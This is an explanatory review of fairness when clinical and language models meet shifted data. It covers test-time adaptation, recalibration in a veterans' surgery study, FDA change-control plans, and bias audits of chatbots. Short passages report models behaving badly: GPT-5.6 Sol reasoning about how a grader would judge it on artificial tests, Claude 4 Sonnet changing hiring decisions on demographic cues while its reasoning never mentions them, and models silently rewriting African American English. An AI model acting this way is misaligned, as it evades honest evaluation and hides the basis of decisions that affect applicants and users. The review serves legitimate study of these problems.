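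It is hard to predict which part of a network is best to adapt. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept a pretrained X-ray network fixed and trained small additions to detect eight findings. The network's early layers carried the least information about race, yet additions that used those layers had the largest performance gaps between subgroups. They found no consistent link between the choice of layers and fairness, so developers have to measure the gaps for each option.

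Retraining is common, but Davis, Walsh and Matheny argue that it isn't always the best choice. It discards what the old model had learned, can overfit a small recent sample and may perform no better than recalibration. The new outcomes may also have improved because the old model prompted treatment. A model retrained on the city records in the ventilator example would underestimate the risk patients face without treatment and might stop flagging those who benefit most from it.

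New data from the target population can nevertheless greatly reduce disparities between groups. *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations* describes models moved to Virginia from elsewhere (Medicaid is US public health insurance for people with low incomes). The largest difference between any two racial or ethnic groups in true or false positive rates was 0.897 for a model trained only on data from outside Virginia and 0.132 to 0.157 for four models that used Virginia data.

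Those models also differed in design, so the new data may not explain the whole improvement. The results were erratic for Native Americans, who numbered only 53 in the test set. The source model wrongly flagged 92% of those without the outcome, while a model trained only on Virginia data missed 80% of those with it.

### Adapting without outcomes

In *domain adaptation*, developers train a model before launch on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. *FairDomain* (2024) reports that gaps between groups generally grew when models moved to a different type of eye image. Adding a fairness component to an existing adaptation method improved both accuracy and fairness on the new images. *Domain adaptive uplift modeling across heterogeneous mental health cohorts* reports demographic gaps that were small to begin with and that adaptation left largely unchanged.

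*Test-time adaptation* keeps changing a model after launch as new inputs arrive. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), some versions require preparation during the original training. Others work on any finished model but must rely on signals that may be wrong, usually the model's own predictions.

Many adaptation methods minimise *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when a score is 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1. After each batch of inputs, they adjust some of the model's parameters to make its predictions more confident. A score of 0.6 tends to move towards 1 and a score of 0.4 towards 0, whether or not the original prediction was right. If old X-ray machines have lowered the scores of rural pneumonia patients to 0.4, adaptation may lower them further. When a model makes more mistakes on one group, adaptation can reinforce more mistakes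 in that group.

Few tests measure the effect by group. One of the clearest comes from Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, who compared methods on 133,782 online comments. The model had to recognise toxic comments, but in its training data toxicity went together with mentions of certain demographic groups. The team divided the comments by the group mentioned and by whether they were toxic, and recorded accuracy in the worst category:

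| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.4% |
| Seven existing methods | 55.4% to 56.6% |
| SHOT | 13.9% |
| TACT, the team's own method | 71.8% |

SHOT makes a model's predictions more confident and pushes it to use all its categories. The second aim may have caused the damage, since most comments are not toxic. On images of possible tumours from another hospital, SHOT raised overall accuracy from 62% to 80%, so its success in one setting did not guarantee that it was safe for the worst-served group in another.

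TACT removes a suspected shortcut. For each comment, it makes many copies with an added sentence that mentions a demographic group. The toxicity of the comment should stay the same, so any change in the model's features reflects the mention. TACT finds the direction e in which the features z vary most across the copies and removes it:

new features = z − (z · e) × e

The developer has to know the shortcut in advance to write suitable sentences. Liu and colleagues also used the test labels to choose every method's settings. A developer wouldn't have those labels after launch, so all the methods might do worse in practice.

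Results for speech and video are mixed. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a test by Shi and colleagues in which adaptation slightly reduced average errors in recognising children's speech but increased them for some children. It also describes a method that reduced errors for elderly people and people with speech disorders by fitting a few parameters to each speaker. In *Temporal Consistency based Test Time Adaptation*, Honarmand, Mutlu and colleagues trained a gender classifier to give consistent predictions from one video frame to the next, since a face doesn't change between frames. This reduced disparities across skin tones and ages.

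The word "fair" in a title does not always refer to groups of people. *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) evaluates its method on standard collections of object images.

Adaptation can also break a model. In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a standard entropy method was right on only 6.1% of images with one kind of noise, and on 43.0% with an added penalty for unbalanced predictions. *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance* reports that entropy methods drift towards the categories that appear in the incoming data. If a clinic saw no cases of a rare disease for months, its model might become less able to recognise the next case.

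For these reasons, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) call adaptation "only a temporary solution" in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* and pair it with an alarm that uses the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors. Because adaptation can make a model overconfident, they reset the alarm's cut-off after each update, using labelled source data. The alarm tracks the average error since launch across all patients, so a hospital concerned about fairness would need a separate alarm for each group.

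### Ten years of updates to surgical models

The most detailed evidence on updates and fairness comes from Davis and colleagues, who studied 1,739,666 operations on about one million US veterans between 2013 and 2023. They trained three models on data from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Each was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They then followed two versions of each model from 2014 to 2023, one left unchanged and one updated when its calibration deteriorated.

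The updating worked as follows:

1. A calibration curve, revised as new cases arrived, tracked how predicted risks compared with actual outcomes.
2. A drift detector called Adwin looked for a rise in calibration errors. When it found one, it also selected a window of recent cases that reflected the new pattern.
3. A statistical test used those cases to choose between no change, an intercept correction, linear recalibration and flexible recalibration. It preferred small changes.

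This process updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. It never retrained the forests, so the results show only the effects of recalibration.

Updates helped overall performance more than fairness. They kept the mortality and pneumonia models calibrated but did not restore their accuracy. For the readmission model they restored both, although the updated model caught a smaller share of readmissions than the original had in 2013. The effects on the gaps between groups varied:

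| Model and measure | Groups | Gap without updates | Effect of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | Returned it to near its original size |
| Mortality, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | Slowed the widening |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Black and white patients | Widened | Helped both groups but did not close the gap |
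| Pneumonia, calibration | Women and men | Narrowed | Kept it from narrowing |
| Readmission, accuracy | Black and white patients | Stable | No effect |

A narrower gap between groups did not always mean better predictions. In the unchanged pneumonia model, the calibration gap between men and women shrank because predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about the same. Updates improved calibration for both groups, but more for men, so the gap was larger than in the unchanged model.

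The accuracy gaps can also be misleading. In 2013, the models were 9 to 13 points more accurate for women than for men because they raised fewer false alarms for women. But they also caught a smaller share of women's complications, by 14 points for readmission and 18 points for pneumonia. Only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how the model classifies the other 98% and is a poor measure of missed cases.

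### Why the larger group dominated

Men accounted for 91% of the operations, and all three steps of the updating process pooled men and women. Suppose that, among patients with a score of 10%, men's true risk rises to 15% while women's stays at 10%. The pooled risk is then about 14.5%, and recalibration gives all of these patients that score. The error falls from 5 percentage points to 0.5 for men but rises from zero to 4.5 for women.

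If women's risk rises to 15% instead, the pooled risk is only about 10.5%. The drift detector may not detect the change, and even if it does, the updated model will still underestimate women's risk by 4.5 points. The effect was milder in the veterans' data, where updates improved calibration for both sexes. Men benefited more in the pneumonia model, and Davis and colleagues consider the size of the male group a likely reason.

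Separate recalibration for each group would avoid this problem, but it needs enough outcomes from the smaller group. The study included about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, and fewer than 90 of them would have developed pneumonia. A developer could use data from a longer period for women, though the correction would then react more slowly to changes. Another option is to start from the pooled correction and adjust it for each group only as far as that group's data support.

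Another option is to update the model when unfairness rises. Barrainkua and colleagues describe an adaptive random forest by Zhang and colleagues that responds to both rising unfairness and falling performance, and accounts for fairness when it adapts. A simpler safeguard is to test every proposed update on each group and reject it if it makes results worse for any group by more than a set amount.

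The study by Davis and colleagues was exploratory. The team tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance level than usual (1% instead of 5%). Only the groups of Black and white patients were large enough to compare by race. The findings come from one health system, and full retraining might have had different effects.

### One model for all sites, or one for each?

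Hospitals can share a model, build their own, or adjust a shared model locally. A shared model has the most training data, which helps small groups, but it may be wrong for a particular site. A local model fits the site better if there are enough cases. Even estimating a 10% pneumonia rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 patients. If a tenth of a hospital's patients are rural, it needs about 8,600 patients to make the same estimate for its rural patients.

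Davis, Walsh and Matheny recommend choosing between local and central maintenance based on the model's purpose. Models that guide treatment should be accurate for local patients, so it makes sense to update them locally. Models that compare hospital quality should be maintained centrally. If each hospital recalibrated its own model, a hospital with a rising death rate would soon have a model that predicted more deaths, and its results would look normal. Similarly, recalibrating a model to a group that receives poor care could make that group's bad outcomes look expected.

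Adjusting a shared model is a practical compromise. At Vanderbilt, a readmission model from Ontario was recalibrated to local patients, and its calibration showed no significant trend over its first two and a half years. That result is for all patients together, so it doesn't show whether the model stayed fair.

Local adjustment is not always possible. Licences for commercial models may forbid it, and poor documentation can make it impractical. Small hospitals may also lack the staff and data, so if every site had to maintain its own model, patients at the poorest hospitals could get the worst models. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that small hospitals share the work of monitoring and updating models, and that vendors document their maintenance plans and send updates to all customers.

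Whichever arrangement a hospital chooses, it should test the model on its own patients before launch, because fairness at one site did not reliably predict fairness at another in the chest X-ray studies. *Local validation* of this kind could proceed in four steps:

1. Run the model silently and collect outcomes for a random sample of patients in each group.
2. Compare calibration and error rates between groups with limits set in advance.
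3. If the model fails, adjust its scores or thresholds on part of the local data and test the result on the rest.
4. List the groups that are too small to assess, and follow them more closely after launch.

A later update calls for the same checks, since it produces a model that nobody has yet tried at that site.

### Rules on changing a model

A manufacturer that sells a medical device in the United States may need the FDA's permission to change it significantly. If every correction required a new application, the manufacturer might leave a biased model in use while it waited. The FDA therefore accepts *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer describes future changes. The FDA can authorize these changes as part of the original application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined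 Change Control Plan* (2025).

A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the pneumonia model, the parts might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Recalibrate the scores for each hospital, without new inputs or new uses |
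| Methods | Use at least 2,000 recent patients with confirmed outcomes, and test on others; reject the update if the false-negative rate of any group rises by more than 2 points |
| Impact | Explain how recalibration could harm small groups and how the test would detect this |

The 2-point limit is only an example, but some limit for each group is worth including. An update like the one in the veterans' study, which helped men more than women, could pass a check of overall performance alone.

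A plan covers only the changes it describes. The FDA's guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the guidance is not legally binding and sets out the FDA's current recommendations. In the European Union, providers of older high-risk systems have a reason to prefer small corrections, because a significant design change would end their exemption from the AI Act's rules.

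Staff also need to know when a model is updated. If doctors have learned to treat a rural patient's score of 0.4 as an underestimate, they will overreact once an update corrects it to 0.61. Davis, Walsh and Matheny cite a surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent updates and asks users to report concerns. A larger revision, or the return of a model the hospital had paused, may need a fuller explanation.

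### When to withdraw a model

A hospital should consider withdrawing a model when no available update makes it acceptable, or when the licence forbids the necessary update. Withdrawal is also reasonable if an important input has disappeared or the hospital can no longer obtain the outcomes it needs to check for harm. Davis, Walsh and Matheny also call for guidance on what to tell staff while a model is paused.

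The size of the fairness gap is not enough to settle the question, because patients will still need care without the model. Suppose these are the shares of pneumonia cases missed:

| | City | Rural | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with the model | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Doctors without the model | 25% | 35% | 10 points |

Withdrawing the model would halve the gap but leave both groups worse off, so the hospital would do better to keep using it while working on a correction for rural patients. If doctors alone missed only 20% of rural cases, the model would be harming rural patients, and the hospital could stop using it for them immediately.

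To make this comparison, the hospital needs to know how well doctors perform without the model in each group, which it can measure during a silent trial. These figures may go out of date as staff rely on the model and lose practice, so a hospital that expects to pause a model should also check that staff can still work without it.

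## How does the problem change for general-purpose language models?

A language model can treat groups alike on a standard bias test but differently when the prompt resembles real use. For these models, the shift that matters is often between the prompts researchers write to test for bias and the prompts people write in practice.

The pneumonia model had one task, and the hospital could inspect its training records. A general-purpose model learns from a large body of text that outsiders can't examine, and people use it to screen job applicants, tutor children, write stories and give advice. A company that uses such a model can't calculate how common its prompts were in the training data, but it can compare them with the prompts in a bias test, so "source data" here mostly means test prompts.

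### Fairness without a single outcome

Some kinds of shift keep their meaning. Requests about work may become more common (covariate shift), or more users may be non-native speakers of English (demographic shift). Label shift and prevalence shift need an outcome Y, and many requests have none. A bedtime story is neither right nor wrong, so nobody can calculate its false-negative rate. What a tester can measure depends on the task:

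| Task | Example | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| There is a right answer | Finding a diagnosis in a patient's notes | Error rates, as before |
| The model decides, but nobody learns the true outcome | Choosing applicants to interview | Rates of positive decisions |
| The answer should not depend on the group | Advice on whether an employer broke the law | Whether the advice stays the same |
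| There is no right answer | Writing a story | Stereotypes, tone, who appears in the text |

Language models also make one kind of test easier. A hospital can't turn a city patient into a rural one, but a tester can change the name on a résumé and leave every other word alone. Let Ŷ be 1 if the model recommends an interview. For résumés x in a context c, such as a particular company's instructions,

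gap(c) = average over x of [Ŷ(x, first name, c) − Ŷ(x, second name, c)]

Both groups have identical qualifications, so a different mix of applicants can't explain the gap. The gap still depends on the context c, so a model with no gap in the test context may have one in the employer's context.

### Hiring prompts with a real company in them

Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this change of context in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed race and gender bias from hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks got the same result with similar prompts based on short invented scenarios or real résumés from information technology. They then added details an employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to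 accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt still contained one of four warnings against bias, and they averaged the results over the four.

| Prompt | Models | Gap in interview rates, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Four open models | About 2 points or less |
| With details about Meta | Mistral Small 24B, an open model | 11 points |
| With details about Meta, yes-or-no answer | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
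| The same, with reasoning before the answer | The same three | None measurable |
| The same, with reasoning and the top-10% rule | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The gap returned |

Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12 points. An audit that tested only for bias against Black or female applicants would have missed it. The bias remained about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, so those phrases do not seem to explain its direction.

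Even with names removed from the résumés, the models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, though Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal more than race. Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

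The threshold effect from the thermometer example may explain this, though the study did not test it. A stricter or more detailed prompt may put more candidates close to the cut-off, which would widen the gap even if the model's preference is no stronger.

### Correcting the model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the demographic signal from the models' *activations*, the lists of numbers a network calculates as it processes text:

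1. Run the model on invented scenarios that differ only in race or gender, and average the activations for each group.
2. Find the direction u that separates the two averages, after scaling each activation by how much it normally varies.
3. Measure how far each average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. In use, move every activation v to that midpoint:

new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

If one group averages 1 along this direction and the other averages 3, every activation ends up at 2, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. Deleting the direction instead, as TACT does with its suspected shortcut, badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

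The correction usually reduced gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5, with the same realistic prompts on which the written warnings had failed. It also worked on the college résumés, even though the directions came from scenarios that used other signals. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models.

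The correction requires access to the model's internals, so the tests covered only open models. An employer that rents a commercial model can usually change only the prompt. The study also compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women, and most prompts lacked a detailed job description, so a real hiring system could behave differently.

### Do standard benchmarks predict bias in use?

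The hiring study changed the context of one task. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked whether short tests predict bias in longer writing. They studied links between gender and 40 occupations in seven models, three from the Llama 2 family and four from Flan-PaLM.

The short tests used isolated sentences. In one, the model had to decide whether "he" or "she" referred to a physician or a secretary. In another, it continued a fragment such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to have each job, profiles of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for people learning English. The team generated 30 or 64 texts per job and counted pronouns to see whether each was about a man or a woman.

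They calculated three scores. With p_m and p_f as the shares of texts about men and women for a given job, two of them are

neutrality = average over jobs of |p_m − p_f|

skew = average over jobs of (p_m − p_f)

The third measures how far the texts follow existing stereotypes. The choice of measure matters because a model that made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man would have a skew of zero but a neutrality of 1, the worst possible value.

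Among the Llama models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three short tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of score and realistic task, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a good result on stories did little to predict the result on reading exercises. Three models is a small sample, though the results for Flan-PaLM were similar. The models are also old, and the team created its own prompts rather than sampling what users write.

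Newer models have not made standard tests more dependable. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two question sets. One was BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes, and the other tests whether a model recognises when groups should be treated differently. They varied only the format, presenting the answer choices in 11 ways and asking for the answer either before or after the reasons, and ran each of the 22 combinations five times.

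For a typical model and topic, layout explained 55% to 61% of the variation in BBQ scores and 85% to 90% in the other set. These percentages compare layout with random variation between runs of the same model, so they don't show that layout matters more than the choice of model. On a scale from −1 to 1, GLM 4.7 Flash scored −0.002 (almost perfectly fair) on questions about physical appearance with one layout and 0.122 with another. Layout also changed the order of the models, so a buyer could reverse a ranking by replacing letters with bullet points.

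Tang and colleagues propose watching behaviour in conversation instead. Two copies of a model discuss a question, and one of them has an assigned identity, such as a Black physician. The measure is how often a copy gives way:

shift rate = P(new answer = the other's previous answer | their previous answers differed)

A model is unfair on this measure if, for example, it concedes less often when the other speaker is a woman. Across 8 million conversations, each model showed its own pattern, and these patterns recurred across question sets. This makes the measure more stable than a test score, but a debate between two copies of a model over a quiz question is still very different from a conversation with a person asking for help.

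The way a tester signals a user's demographic group can also change the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares cues such as a stored note that the user's name is Tyrone and a note that the user is a Black male. The users ask for medical, legal or salary advice that should not depend on race or gender. The cues led to inconsistent conclusions, so findings from an audit based on names alone may not hold for users who state their identity.

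*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) argues that a model can refuse requests equally often for every group yet answer some groups less politely or less confidently. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly rewrites open-ended questions and keeps those that bring out bias. This search is good at finding questions that expose bias, such as those about parenting, but it can't measure how often users ask them.

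### Dialect, first language and other cues in the writing

Most users don't state their group, but their writing may reveal it. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), an earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues found that models made fairly positive statements about African Americans when a prompt named the group, but negative judgements when only the dialect of a text suggested it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models trained with human feedback. That training had apparently changed what the models said about race without removing the association with dialect.

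The training data are a plausible cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets, partly because quality filters remove it disproportionately. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were also about 4% less accurate on average for texts in the dialect and often scored standard English higher.

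These figures describe what goes into chatbots and don't measure how the strongest models of 2026 respond. But the problem has not disappeared. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that language models change African American English into standard English without telling the user, and describes an attempt to reduce this by adjusting the models' activations.

Newer tests try to imitate how cues arise in conversation. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) builds matched five-turn conversations from 50 scenarios. In one version, each user turn contains a hint about race, gender or age, such as a food or hobby. In the other, the hints are neutral. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) pairs five AI tutors with a simulated student whose first language, immigration background, gender or family income varies while the question stays the same.

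This design isolates how the tutor reacts to the cue, but it can't detect every disadvantage. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions written in standard English and 85% of those written in beginners' English. The test won't detect this gap if the questions mention the student's first language but are all in standard English. To find it, a tester has to use questions that learners wrote. These questions have right answers, so the tester can compare error rates again.

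### Measuring bias in real conversations

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the first large study of real chatbot use, examined how ChatGPT's responses varied with the user's name. It applied three measures of fairness to six models, 66 tasks, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The study covered millions of conversations, too many for people to read, so it used a language model to look for differences in the responses and harmful stereotypes, and human raters checked the model's judgements. The study was mainly in English and can't cover people who never give their names.

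OpenAI has since turned part of this work into a test that it repeats for new models. The user gives a name typical of men or women, such as Brian or Ashley, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". An older model, GPT-4o, rates harmful differences between the responses. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's safety, OpenAI published these scores, where lower is better:

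| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

GPT-5.5's score was within the margins of error of the two models before it, so the series shows no clear trend, despite the apparent improvement up to GPT-5.4 and the later rise. OpenAI repeated the test for the GPT-5.6 models.

The scores also only estimate bias in ordinary use. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts that it considered about ten times harder than normal traffic, then divided the results by ten. This in effect gives every prompt and every model the same importance weight. If a new version halved the bias on the hard prompts but changed nothing on ordinary ones, the published score would halve even though most users would see no difference. OpenAI also picked prompts on which GPT-4o-mini was often biased, so the test may miss weaknesses that only later models have.

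Comparisons over a longer period are riskier still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its own, because graders, datasets and policies change. Even results reported under an older model's name may come from a later version of that model.

Replaying real conversations avoids some of these problems. To compare GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, OpenAI took records of its staff's coding sessions, cut them off partway and had both models continue from the same point. OpenAI was looking for misbehaviour by coding agents, but a developer could check for bias the same way by changing the user's name or dialect. Realistic prompts can also reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because it is considering how it will be graded. On some artificial tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning included discussion of how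 a grader would judge it, but this almost never happened in simulations of real use.

Outside researchers rarely have such records. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compares users of two companion chatbots, Replika and Character.AI, by calculating

Δ = P(type of reply | type of message, group 1) − P(type of reply | type of message, group 0)

Comparing replies to the same type of message serves the same purpose as matching patients on their charts. In one comparison of users seeking help, those with a strong bond to the chatbot received advice 19 points less often and warmth 10 points more often. Differences between demographic groups were smaller, and the study treats them all as exploratory because several groups contained very few users.

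### When someone else controls the model

An employer or hospital that rents a model may not know when the provider changes it. An update can open a fairness gap even if the users and their prompts stay the same. This is not a distribution shift in the strict sense, and tests for changes in the inputs won't detect it. The organization can ask the provider for a fixed version, and should repeat its bias tests before moving to a new one.

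Such a test doesn't require access to the model's internals. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests a system that grades call-centre workers. The test swaps names or dialect markers in a call and checks whether the grade changes. It also adds old coaching notes, such as "needs more empathy", to see whether they affect the grade.

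Paired prompts reduce the sample an employer needs. Suppose a name change alters the decision on 10% of résumés, 7.5% in favour of one group and 2.5% in favour of the other. The employer would need about 310 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point gap at the 5% significance level. Comparing separate applicants with interview rates of 50% and 55% would take about 1,560 people in each group. The employer should use its own job descriptions and instructions, because these changed the results in the hiring study.

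Paired tests can't replace records of what happens to real users, but the deployer seldom knows which groups those users belong to. The tests also don't solve the problem of selective labels, because an employer sees only how the people it hired perform. Only the provider can retrain the model, so correcting a bias may depend on the provider and deployer sharing what they know.
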